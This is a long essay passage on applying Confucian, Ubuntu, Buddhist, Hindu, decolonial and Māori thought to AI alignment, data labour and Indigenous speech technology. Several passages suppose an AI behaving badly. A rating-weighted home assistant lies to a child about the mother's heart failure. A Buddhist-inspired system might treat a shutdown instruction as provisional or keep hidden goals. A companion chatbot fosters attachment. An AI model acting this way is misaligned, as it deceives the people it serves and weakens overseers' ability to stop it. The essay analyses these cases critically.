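Suppose the mother of the eldest child in the earlier example, who has a job offer abroad, has an AI assistant at home that manages her medicines and reads her hospital letters. One letter says she has heart failure. She asks the assistant to keep this from her child, who would turn down the job if they knew. That evening the child asks the assistant how the mother is.

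**A rights-based assistant** would protect the mother's right to medical privacy and the child's right not to be deceived, so it would tell the child that it cannot discuss the mother's health. It would need a list of who may see which records, a fixed ban on false statements, and exceptions for emergencies. This design is fairly easy to check, but the child may guess the truth from the refusal.

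**A preference-based assistant** would choose the reply that people rate highest. Below are invented ratings, from 0 to 10, that the mother and child might give three replies.

| Reply | Mother | Child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is fine | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Please ask her | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| She has heart failure | 1 | 9 | 10 |

With equal weights, the assistant discloses the illness. But the mother is its main user, so the developer might multiply her ratings by a weight *w*. The lie then scores 9*w* and disclosure scores *w* + 9, so the lie wins once *w* exceeds 1.125. "Please ask her" does not win at any weight. The software would need a model that predicts ratings and a setting for *w*, and slightly raising *w* would replace full disclosure with a lie. The developer could prevent this with a very large penalty for lying, but that would amount to adding a right.

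**A role-based assistant** would first have to establish its role toward each of them. Under Liu's rules, it is the mother's carer and owes her loyalty, which Liu interprets as giving counsel rather than blind obedience. It would keep the secret for now, but tell her that her child cannot care for her properly without knowing, and offer to help her explain. Wong's approach also supports this, because the secret prevents the child from fulfilling a child's role. Liu exempts robots from filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents, because exclusive devotion to a designer or adopted parent could be dangerous.

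Liu's rules leave open what the assistant should tell the child that evening. She rejects a flat ban on lying because a lie is sometimes the more virtuous choice, so even "she is fine" might be allowed. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, she asks the public whether robots should lie and which virtue matters more when honesty and loyalty conflict.

The role-based software would need to record how the people are related, what duties each relationship carries, and what the mother asked. Its trainers would also have to judge its conduct over weeks, since someone rating one reply at a time might mistake good counsel for nagging. The advice to the mother is the best feature of this design, but a rights-based assistant could give it too. A sensible product would probably combine a duty to counsel with privacy rules and a ban on lying.

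A Confucian might also object to the assistant's presence in the home. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that AI without felt emotion or *ren* could disrupt social relationships. If an assistant cared for the mother very well, the child might find it easier to stop visiting. *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* concludes that existing arguments do not justify eldercare robots on Confucian grounds, although technology can sometimes be appropriate.

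### Confucianism as four values

Recent attempts to put these traditions into software are much simpler than the philosophy. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PICACO*, represent Confucianism by four values from a standard psychological list: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. They represent "Modern Liberalism" by universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and searches for a better instruction:

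1. The model answers 50 prompts several times under the current instruction.
2. A program keeps the answers with the highest scores on

   β Σ log q(vₖ | x, y) − log q(s | x, y),

   where x is the prompt and y the answer. The first term rises as the answer expresses each value vₖ more clearly, the second penalizes copying from the example text s, and β balances the two.
3. The program chooses a new instruction that makes such answers more likely, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

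GPT-4o then judged the answers to 800 new prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. With no value instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 3.41 on Confucianism and 2.66 on liberalism. After optimization, it scored 3.79 and 3.14. Even its optimized liberal score was lower than its Confucian score without instruction, which is odd because survey studies find that chatbots lean Western. Polite, cautious answers probably score well on benevolence and security, while few answers express hedonism, so the test seems to measure something much more general than Confucian ethics.

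The four values also leave out roles, ritual and harmony. Conformity is close to the mere agreement that the *Analects* criticizes. Jiang and colleagues found that some high-scoring answers only named the values and were irrelevant to the prompt, so they adjusted the scores for relevance.

Other projects acknowledge similar gaps. *ArGen* (2025) turns principles from Dharmic traditions, which originated in India, into machine-readable rules, and calls this kind of translation "inherently reductive". *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves open how agents could learn role obligations inspired by *ren*. It also suggests rewarding small, reversible actions in the spirit of Daoist *wu-wei*, or non-coercive action, a proposal that would be easier to test. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) comes closer to role ethics by testing how sensitive models are to context in scenarios where roles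 conflict.

### Ubuntu and Buddhist proposals

Ubuntu is an African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi has argued that AI inherited a Western picture of people as separate, rational individuals, and that an ethics of relationships would better reveal harm to communities. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) uses Ubuntu to derive design principles for trust, which it treats as a moral relationship and not only a matter of procedures such as audit trails. It finds that AI researchers' accounts of trust in Ubuntu tend to be superficial. An assistant designed this way might treat the mother's illness as a concern of her whole family, including the younger siblings. That could bring her more support but would also make her privacy harder to protect.

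*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes four Buddhist principles for AI. A system following them would monitor itself for hidden goals (*mindfulness*), treat every goal as provisional (*emptiness*), avoid setting itself against others (*non-duality*), and have a reason to relieve suffering (*boundless care*). Treating goals as provisional is meant to keep the system from pursuing any of them to a disastrous extreme. But the system might also treat an instruction to accept shutdown as provisional. Safety would then depend heavily on boundless care, and a model can write compassionately without acting that way.

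### Tan Zhi Xuan's case and a reply

In a 2020 talk, Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that alignment researchers worked within a small corner of philosophy. In Xuan's view, they tended to favour neural networks over symbols and learning from data over explicit reasoning. They also tended to see people as driven by rewards, to equate rationality with maximizing expected value, and to judge actions by outcomes. Xuan gave four reasons to look further:

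- Useful ideas may lie outside the traditions that researchers know.
- People who are unsure about morality should not rely on a single theory.
- More people would accept AI that reflected several traditions.
- Respect for people includes letting them choose their own ideals.

Xuan's main example was *li* (ritual propriety). On one reading of Confucius, norms come before preferences and shape them, whereas game theorists usually explain norms as tools for coordinating what people already want. For example, someone can want to bow to a teacher only where bowing already expresses respect. If so, a system that only learns each person's preferences and adds them up leaves out how norms shaped those preferences, and it should also model how people learn norms.

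A second example came from Buddhism. If an AI's concepts change as it learns, a goal expressed in the old concepts may lose its meaning. The Madhyamaka school holds that no description of the world is uniquely correct, though some are better at relieving suffering. Xuan suggested that an AI might likewise choose its concepts for a purpose. One commenter feared that the AI could then redefine them to justify something terrible.

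The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied online that this breadth matters most if the plan is to define "the good" and have AI maximize it. Shah sees the core problem as finding a general method for getting a system to pursue a specific task as people intended. Markets, governments and public pressure would then decide which tasks AI performs. Xuan objected that following common sense may be about as hard as defining the good, because common sense includes social and moral sense. Shah answered that children learn common sense without a theory of ethics, and that a system that does not push its goals to extremes can tolerate small errors about them.

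Shah seems right that developers can build a safe assistant without deciding whether Confucius was right. Language models have since learned much common sense from text, as Shah expected. But "look after my mother" is a specific task that carries expectations about family secrets, and these differ between families and societies. Current models understate such differences, so Xuan's argument still holds for interpreting tasks, even if it is less convincing as a claim about AI safety in general.

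*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Xuan co-wrote, proposes that a general-purpose assistant follow the ideals appropriate to an assistant, and that people's preferences count only as evidence of those ideals. This is close to role ethics but does not depend on Confucius. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also moves away from individual intentions, partly because aligning AI may mean one group imposes its values on others.

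### Dissent and hierarchy

Harmony can become an excuse for silencing people. Chinese internet users use "harmonize" as slang for "censor", and harmony is one of the official values that China's rules require chatbots to embody. A Confucian can answer that censorship produces sameness, which the *Analects* distinguishes from harmony. Wong explains that harmony presupposes difference, rules out unprincipled compromise and prevents any one element from dominating. In the *Zuozhuan*, for example, a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes.

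This is a good account of what "harmony" means, but it doesn't protect dissenters when a ruler decides what counts as harmonious. Developers could test for the difference between harmony and agreement by checking whether a minority's objections ever change a system's behaviour, since a system that never changes in response has produced agreement at best.

Roles raise a similar problem, since three of the five classical relationships rank one person above the other, and the sibling relationship often does too. If a husband asks the assistant to hide his wife's diagnosis from her, for example, a model trained on traditional roles might treat that as his decision. Williams and Zhu (2026) acknowledge the "strict patriarchal origins" of Confucian role ethics and begin to develop a feminist version for robots.

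Confucians reply that a ruler, husband or parent also has duties, and that someone who neglects them does not deserve the title. Zhu and colleagues say that a good friend must object to wrongdoing, and Liu wants robots to refuse immoral requests. According to *Role Ethics and Criticism*, Rosemont and Ames also judge how people perform their roles by standards such as growth and harmony. One can condemn an oppressive marriage by these standards, but they are not roles, so role ethics needs something beyond roles to criticize roles. The wife's right to her own medical records would protect her more reliably than an AI assistant's judgement about her growth.

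### A new target or a different machine

Most of these proposals keep existing kinds of AI system and change the values they aim for. Jiang and colleagues change only the instruction given to the model. A developer could add Liu's rules to a constitution like Anthropic's, and Zhu and colleagues' role-based approach mainly changes how a robot words its replies.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that preference optimization cannot represent relational ethics at all because obligations are not preferences. Its example is a companion chatbot whose memory, emotional mirroring and constant persona create attachment over weeks. Each reply may be harmless. If raters score replies separately, the total reward is

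r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x_T, y_T),

where xₜ is the user's message at step *t* and yₜ the reply, and a harm that depends on the whole series can go unnoticed. However, a developer can instead use one reward for the entire history,

R(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_T, y_T).

Shah made this general point to Xuan, who agreed that such rewards can express nearly anything but doubted that they are a good way to think about values. The claim of impossibility is therefore too strong, but the practical problem is serious, because one training example might require months of conversation and the family's verdict at the end. A system trained this way would differ from current chatbots in its data and somewhat in its learning method, but it could still be a language model running on the same chips.

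The larger difference would be in purpose, since a Confucian assistant should help people live their roles well, even if they then use it less. A company that earns money from frequent use has a reason not to build one. Such an assistant would partly meet Hui's test of knowledge and purpose, and a community in any country could build it.

*Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025) discusses embedding rites in *qi*, the word for tools and vessels that Hui pairs with Dao. But the *Analects* says that the gentleman is not a *qi*, which commentators usually take to mean that a good person is not limited to one function. Liu's robot, which must put its assigned role first, is a *qi* in this sense. A Confucian could accept that and ask only that the assistant support the family's care for the mother, without expecting it to have *ren*.

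## Decolonial AI and cosmotechnics compared

Confucian, Ubuntu and Buddhist proposals mostly concern the values an AI system should serve. Decolonial critics also ask who chooses those values, who does the work and who profits. Like Hui, they object to a single technology for the whole world, but they trace it to European conquest and focus more on the people exploited through it.

### What outlasts colonial rule

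*Coloniality* means the patterns of power and knowledge that outlast colonial rule. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced the term around 1990 and described four areas of control: the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. For example, Kenya became independent in 1963, but its universities still teach mainly in English, which makes it easier for American AI companies to employ their graduates.

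Mignolo (2011), in *The Darker Side of Western Modernity*, argues that there is no modernity without coloniality. Europe's new science and economy grew up together with the slave trade, and Europeans used their knowledge to justify treating some human lives as dispensable. This history supports the claim that modernity and coloniality arose together, but is weaker support for the claim that they cannot be separated, since nothing about a vaccine or a computer seems to require colonial power.

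Mignolo also distinguishes two challenges to Western leadership. *Dewesternization* shifts power toward the East, while *decoloniality* requires "delinking" from the colonial pattern itself. Most national AI programmes would count as dewesternization at best, which is close to Hui's view that replacing America with China changes little. In an interview with Critical Legal Thinking (2017), Mignolo says decolonial thinkers no longer aim to take over the state because, after independence, local elites in Asia and Africa did what the colonizers had done, but in the name of nationalism.

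The anthropologist Arturo Escobar calls the alternative the *pluriverse*, which he defines in Rorotoko's *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018) as "a world where many worlds fit". The phrase echoes a 1996 declaration by the Zapatistas, a largely Indigenous movement in southern Mexico. In a passage that Morris quotes in a review, Escobar contrasts the pluriverse with the Western idea of a single reality with many cultures, which resembles one shared system with different local settings. Escobar wants more than different settings because he thinks people who design tools also design ways of being.

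### Algorithmic harms and data colonialism

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply coloniality to the AI industry. They describe three kinds of harm:

- *Algorithmic oppression* occurs when automated systems keep one group below another. For example, some hate-speech detectors mark Black Americans' ordinary speech as toxic.
- *Algorithmic exploitation* occurs when the industry takes unfair advantage of people, such as badly paid data labellers. Companies also test products where the law is weak. Cambridge Analytica tried out election tools in Nigeria and Kenya partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's.
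- *Algorithmic dispossession* occurs when rules concentrate power in a few hands. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows that they thought neglected their interests.

"Decolonial AI" proposes three tactics. Engineers should question their assumptions while they build, not only in a review afterwards. Companies should learn from the people they affect, which the paper calls "reverse tutelage". Communities also need enough political strength to contest a system or have it reversed. In one of the paper's examples, users exposed the limitations of a program that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.

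Much of this would be good practice without any theory of colonialism. If a detector misreads Black Americans, engineers can measure and reduce that fault whatever its history. The history mainly helps them decide which groups to check first. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that dividing the world into a powerful centre and a weak periphery can oversimplify people's lives.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now appropriate human life by recording it, much as empires appropriated land. They call this *data colonialism* and set out six tasks, which Mohamed and colleagues summarize as reframing what data is for, restoring well-being, naming other world views, gendering, protecting, and creating new social relations. In practice, a company would probably have to show that collecting data served a social purpose, instead of treating everything it can record as free to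 take.

The comparison with land is imperfect. A farmer can no longer plant a field that an empire has seized, whereas people still have their conversations after a company copies them. But they lose control over how the company uses the copies, and they may lose income if a model trained on their work replaces them. These harms are serious, though copyright, privacy and labour law may address them more directly than an analogy with conquest.

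### Duties that depend on context

Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that alignment is colonial when a company treats its own morality as universal. Varshney, who works at IBM, points out that the phrase "helpful, harmless and honest" doesn't specify to whom or in what way. The company decides both, and customers who can access the model only through its service cannot change those decisions.

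His alternative draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, the duties everyone shares, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on a person's role and situation. Everyone should tell the truth, but a doctor may lie to spare a patient from shock. An assistant that reasoned this way might tell a child in one family that their mother, who has heart failure, is fine, but refuse to tell a child in another family the same thing.

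Varshney sets four requirements. Developers must be able to tune the model, and its values must come from the communities that will use it. The model should also be able to learn values from stories, art and ritual as well as from commands. All this must be affordable. He illustrates the last with Ekalavya, a tribal youth in the *Mahābhārata* who masters archery in front of a statue of the teacher who refused him. The teacher then demands his right thumb as a fee. Similarly, open weights would be of little use to a community that could not afford to adapt them.

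To keep costs down, Varshney recommends low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A eight rows, the correction has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Communities would share their corrections in an open library. A controller would then choose which to apply to each request, and learn from feedback which choices worked.

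Part of this is already practical. Jacaranda Health trained Llama 2 on a further 322 million tokens of Kiswahili to make UlizaLlama, which answers questions about health and farming in East Africa. The controller is less certain to work, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good choice. If it learned from users' ratings, maximizing ratings would become the universal standard governing all the local ones. Varshney also concedes that no benchmarks exist for harms that depend on context.

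A community's approval does not make its values acceptable. Varshney acknowledges that critics associate Hindu tradition with caste and patriarchy, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. His scheme could exclude such uses through a shared duty not to harm others, but it would then need some universal values and somebody with the authority to enforce them.

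### Hui's complaint about postcolonial thought

Hui has faulted postcolonial thinkers for failing to address technology. In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, he develops this objection against the philosopher Enrique Dussel, who hoped that cultures would learn from European modernity while criticizing it from their own standpoints. Hui asks how such a dialogue between cultures could work when technology has already transformed all the participants. In a note, he says Mignolo confirmed to him that technology has no central role in Dussel's theory.

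Hui takes his historical example from Arnold Toynbee. In the sixteenth century, East Asian countries turned Europeans away because the Europeans brought their religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth, these countries accepted the technology alone, believing it neutral. By 1923 the Chinese Science Society had a song, with words by Hu Shi, about beating and boiling nature until it pushed wagons and delivered letters. Confucian and Daoist thinkers had looked to nature for meaning, so the song suggests that attitudes toward nature had changed along with the tools.

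Hui also criticizes those who look to Indigenous ontologies, or accounts of what exists, for a way out of modernity. Anthropologists such as Philippe Descola have described peoples who do not separate nature from culture as modern Europeans do. Hui takes these accounts seriously, but objects in e-flux that they neglect technology. A different understanding of nature does not by itself produce different technology. He wants Indigenous knowledge to keep developing as well as to be protected.

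The complaint about technology seems fair to Dussel but not to Escobar or Mohamed and colleagues, who write about technology. A narrower version applies to much decolonial AI, whose proponents examine who owns a system and whom it harms more closely than whether a machine could rest on different knowledge. Varshney's library, for example, would contain many moralities, but each would be a correction to the same kind of language model.

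Hui's doubts about Indigenous thought may be too strong. Mignolo points out that the constitutions of Bolivia and Ecuador include Pachamama, an Andean understanding of what Westerners call nature, and he credits this to Indigenous communities and leaders rather than green movements or Marxists. The idea entered modern constitutions without a return to the world before 1492. Hui could reply that this is the kind of future he wants for such knowledge, but then he and Mignolo are closer than his criticism suggests. Māori language technology raises the possibility that Indigenous thought may be able to shape software in the same way.

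### What cosmotechnics leaves out

Decolonial thinkers can answer that Hui says too little about labour, extraction and race. The best-known version of this answer, Luciana Parisi and Ezekiel Dixon-Román's *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* in Social Text, builds on his work. It praises cosmotechnics as a "radical insight" for going beyond a multiculturalism in which every culture follows the same idea of progress. The paper proposes *cosmo-computation*, which would open computing itself to several metaphysical traditions.

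Dixon-Román and Parisi edited issue 123 of e-flux journal with three colleagues, as the Critical Computation Bureau. Their editorial, *Dialogues on Recursive Colonialisms, Speculative Computation, and the Techno-social* (2021), applies Hui's concept of cosmotechnics to computing but adds that cosmo-computation must address the machine "in relation to slavery". It draws on Cedric Robinson's idea of *racial capitalism*, the extraction of value from particular groups based on race. The editors worry that a call for technical difference could become another plea for multiculturalism and leave this extraction in place. In *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics*, Dixon-Román and Parisi (2025) similarly say that technodiversity "may not be enough" to break with racial capitalism.

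The worry is sound, but part of the technical argument is flawed. The Social Text essay connects colonial divide-and-rule with "divide and conquer", a programming technique that splits a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. Sorting a list of names by repeatedly halving it has no evident connection with how an empire governs. The essay also appeals to Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether every program will eventually stop. That limit applies to computation in any culture, so it creates no particular opportunity for non-Western ones.

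A simpler and better argument for their point is that none of the three tests drawn from Hui's work (adoption, different knowledge and purpose, and control) concerns the people who make a technology. A town's AI system would pass all three if the town owned it, could change it freely and based it on its own cosmology, even if the town paid migrants next to nothing to prepare the data. Hui could close this gap by adding the condition that workers be among those able to adopt and control a technology.

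### Four points of comparison

The table compares the two approaches. Decolonial writers differ among themselves, so that column describes a tendency.

| Question | Decolonial AI | Cosmotechnics |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | AI continues colonial patterns of extraction, racial hierarchy and imposed values | One kind of technology has displaced the others and seems the only option |
| Who acts? | Affected communities and social movements, with developers and regulators | Each culture or locality, through its thinkers and engineers |
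| What counts as success? | The people at the bottom gain power, income and recognition of their knowledge | Technologies with different knowledge and purposes exist side by side |
| What should happen to existing models? | Audit them, open them and let communities adapt them; Mignolo would delink from the system behind them | Reappropriate them within another framework, without refusing modern technology |

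Decolonial critics and Hui both reject a universal model with superficial local changes, and neither expects much from a national champion that copies its American counterpart. They disagree about what counts as success. If a foreign company shared profits and decision-making fairly with everyone who worked on its chatbot, many decolonial critics would see real progress, but Hui would still see monotechnology. A system based on new technical knowledge could satisfy Hui's tests even if its makers exploited their workers.

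### Labelling data in Nairobi

Suppose an American company wants its chatbot to avoid violent and abusive text. It pays a contractor in Nairobi, whose staff read thousands of passages and label each as acceptable or harmful. The company then uses the labels to train a filter. OpenAI used Sama, a contractor in Kenya, for this kind of work before it released ChatGPT.

A decolonial critic would first ask why the labelling is done in Nairobi. Mohamed and colleagues note that many labellers live in former colonies, where companies benefit from low pay and weakly enforced labour law. They also admit that the work brings income and flexibility, so ending it could hurt the workers. Varshney adds that contractors make workers apply the client's values, sometimes by withholding pay. A Kenyan labeller who thinks an insult is harmless, or a polite phrase is threatening, therefore has a reason not to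 say so.

This analysis suggests changes to the company's contract, which could set a minimum wage, limit the hours anyone spends on disturbing text, and fund counselling. It could also protect the pay of workers who dispute an instruction and require the contractor to record their objections. Varshney says he pressed IBM to add terms that stop suppliers of human feedback from exploiting workers, so such clauses are feasible.

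Better pay for labellers need not cost much either. In a hypothetical job, a million one-minute judgements would take about 16,700 hours, so paying everyone five dollars an hour more would add about $83,000. By comparison, the final training run of India's Eka-1 cost two to three million dollars. Large projects need far more human work, but the example suggests that low pay is often a choice. If Kenya alone raised its standards, the company could still move the work to a cheaper country. Regulators in the countries where it sells the chatbot could prevent this by requiring the same conditions wherever the labelling takes place.

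Hui's approach would instead describe the workers as adapting to a system whose purpose they did not choose. Even with higher wages, they would still sort speech into someone else's categories, the problem that Mushkani calls ontological flattening. A response closer to technodiversity would let Kenyans decide how to deal with harmful speech and build tools for that purpose. For example, they might build software that calls in a trusted mediator when people quarrel, rather than a filter that scores each sentence.

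That could be a better technology, but it might take years and would not help someone who has to read descriptions of abuse this afternoon. A Kenyan owner could also underpay the people who built it. The decolonial approach therefore offers much more to act on for a developer writing a contract or a regulator deciding what companies must disclose, although ordinary labour law could supply many of the remedies. Hui's ideas are more useful to research funders, because they give a reason to pay for a different kind of system instead of another filter with better-paid labellers.

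## Indigenous data sovereignty and community-built AI

A Kenyan alternative to the speech filter is hypothetical, but Māori organizations in New Zealand have already built speech technology on their own terms. They began with the data because whoever holds the recordings of a language with few speakers has a lot of influence over who can build tools for it.

### Whose rules apply to a recording

In cloud computing, "data sovereignty" usually means that data fall under the law of the country where a company stores them. Supporters of *Indigenous data sovereignty*, as Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) explain in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, want the laws and institutions of an Indigenous nation to govern data that come from that nation, wherever the data are stored. A recording of a Māori elder on a server in Virginia would remain subject to the rules of the elder's tribe.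 A court in Virginia might well disagree, so the idea works mainly through licences, contracts and the policies of research institutions.

Its best-known statement is the CARE principles, which a workshop in Botswana drafted in November 2018. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* summarizes them:

- *Collective benefit*: Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data.
- *Authority to control*: others must recognize their rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
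- *Responsibility*: anyone who works with the data must share how its use supports Indigenous peoples' self-determination and collective benefit.
- *Ethics*: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

CARE is meant to complement an older set of principles, FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two are compatible in principle, since FAIR data can still require permission. But CARE conflicts with open data, and *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) describes a tension between protecting Indigenous rights and supporting open data and machine learning. An open licence lets anyone use a recording for nearly any purpose, and nobody can recall the copies, so the community gives up its authority to control how the recording is used. Collective benefit can also fail, because a village school and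 a company with thousands of engineers receive the same rights, but only the company can train a model.

### Three hundred hours in ten days

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and is responsible to five tribes. Its archive dates back to 1990 and holds over 1,000 hours of native speakers. To make the archive easier to use, the station wanted a speech recognizer, a model that turns audio into text. Training one requires recordings paired with correct transcripts, so Te Hiku asked the public for them. In ten days, 2,500 people recorded more than 200,000 phrases, or about 300 hours of speech.

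*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes the speech recognizers the station built next. The first used DeepSpeech, an open-source design from Mozilla, and learned from nearly 400 hours of speech. The current one uses a design from Nvidia's NeMo toolkit and handles both Māori and New Zealand English. Te Hiku trained it from scratch on its own data, which had grown to about 5,000 hours by 2024. The model has 120 million weights, while the large version of OpenAI's Whisper has 1,550 million.

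The usual measure of such a system is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substitutes, drops and wrongly inserts, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10%. IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives its accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. (An accuracy of 92% would normally mean an error rate of 8%, so the two figures probably come from different versions or tests.)

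The 10% comes from Te Hiku's own benchmark, Te Taumata. Duncan and colleagues had examined FLEURS, a standard benchmark for many languages, and judged its Māori very poor. Its sentences are translated from Wikipedia, and two of its four speakers pronounce the language badly. The translator rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Taumata has 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori in homes with little English. The recognizer is meant mainly to restore the sound of their generation. As it improved on those four speakers, it did worse on FLEURS.

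Te Hiku does not publish Te Taumata because it wants to protect the community's sovereignty over it. This follows from the CARE principles, but it also means that outsiders cannot easily check the 10% figure.

### A lower error rate that made things worse

In the far north, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Early versions of the recognizer handled this pronunciation. The team later trained a version to stop losing text when one speaker took over from another. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that this version had a lower error rate but sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

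Suppose the old version makes 110 errors in 1,000 words. The new version recovers 30 words that the old one missed but splits five *wh* words in two, and each split counts as one substitution and one insertion. The total falls to 90 errors, so the error rate improves from 11% to 9% even though the system now garbles the local dialect.

Te Hiku held back the new version. Its language specialists would have tolerated another new fault, confusing the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical with either one. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the model to write every *h* sound as *h*. It added about 90 hours of regional speech from the public campaign and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. These additions fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate further.

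The episode is the best evidence that community authority affected the engineering as well as the paperwork. Leoni and colleagues work for Te Hiku, so this is the station's own account, but it is specific and includes mistakes the station made.

### Guardianship and the refusal to sell

Companies wanted to buy the recordings, but Te Hiku refused. A sale would probably have brought in little money. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, 300 hours would have sold for $15,000, whereas *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding for the station's work. A sale would also have been hard to undo, since a buyer could have trained any number of models on the recordings.

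Te Hiku Media instead uses a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data people share with it, and others may use the data only to benefit Māori people. Te Hiku argues in the licence that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening access would let others colonize them digitally. It calls the licence a "living license" and expects to revise it.

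Te Hiku built its first recognizer with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's free software, so it can be criticized for benefiting from openness without returning it. The best answer is that sharing requires consent, which Mozilla gave for its software and Te Hiku has not given for its elders' voices. A stronger objection is that Te Hiku's restrictions make things harder for other Māori. A Māori start-up with a good idea has to ask Te Hiku, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says its small team cannot respond to every request, though it gives priority to Indigenous communities.

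### Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognizer that anyone can download. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected.

Te Hiku's staff replied in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result. According to Best of AI's summary of the essay, they also fine-tuned Whisper on their own data and found that it performed much better, but said they would not use such a model in production.

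If the fine-tuned model was as good as they reported, they gave up a lot by refusing to use it. The refusal makes sense if the aim is to establish a rule about consent, because using Whisper would have rewarded the practice they objected to. A family that posts a grandmother's story for relatives has not obviously agreed to its use in a commercial product, even if OpenAI could reply that people had already put the audio online.

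Withdrawing the data later is very difficult. *Māori language governance & removal*, a request by the user mmitchell on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. It was posted on the page of an English-only version. Retraining is the only sure way to remove the recordings' influence, because each one slightly changed weights that all the languages share, but it would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

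Te Hiku's licence has protected its archive, but it could not keep the language out of other companies' models. ChatGPT and Claude now write fluent standard Māori. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to text and audio that companies took from the web without permission. Husband's *Digital Colonisation 2.0* reported in June 2026 that Māori experts were again warning about exploitation by AI.

### A voice for one dialect

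By contrast, a project at the University of Waikato works on a smaller scale and gives control to different people. Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech. Eng then trained three open-source designs and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local machine.

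The voice has a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell it from recordings of a human, they were right 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they did as well as people who could tell in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest.

In the usual legal view, Katipa's voice belongs to her, but Keegan says that in a Māori view it belongs to the collective, as a treasure from her ancestors that she protects for her grandchildren. He has therefore not released the model and is discussing guardianship with her three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. Under Te Hiku's arrangement, by contrast, one broadcaster looks after recordings from contributors around the country.

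### AI that starts from Indigenous knowledge

While Te Hiku and Keegan changed who controls existing kinds of model, other Indigenous researchers want to rethink what AI is. At workshops in Honolulu in 2019, participants asked what AI might have become if Indigenous ways of knowing had shaped it from the start. The resulting *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) offers seven guidelines. "Protocol" here means guidelines for starting and maintaining relationships, including relationships with beings that are not human. One contributor, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite, argues that a proper relationship with AI requires a proper relationship with the land its minerals come from.

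The Abundant Intelligences programme continues this work with a Canadian grant of more than $22 million. In *Abundant intelligences* (2024), Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez criticize a well-known definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

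where V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. Lewis and colleagues object that this makes intelligence the property of a single agent and neglects the relationships it enters.

The formula can include relationships, since an environment may contain other people, but it counts those relationships only through the reward they bring the agent. A relational measure would have to score the relationship itself. For example, it might rate a language tutor by how well a grandchild and grandmother talk to each other after the tutor is switched off. Engineers could try that with current methods, though collecting the data would be slow.

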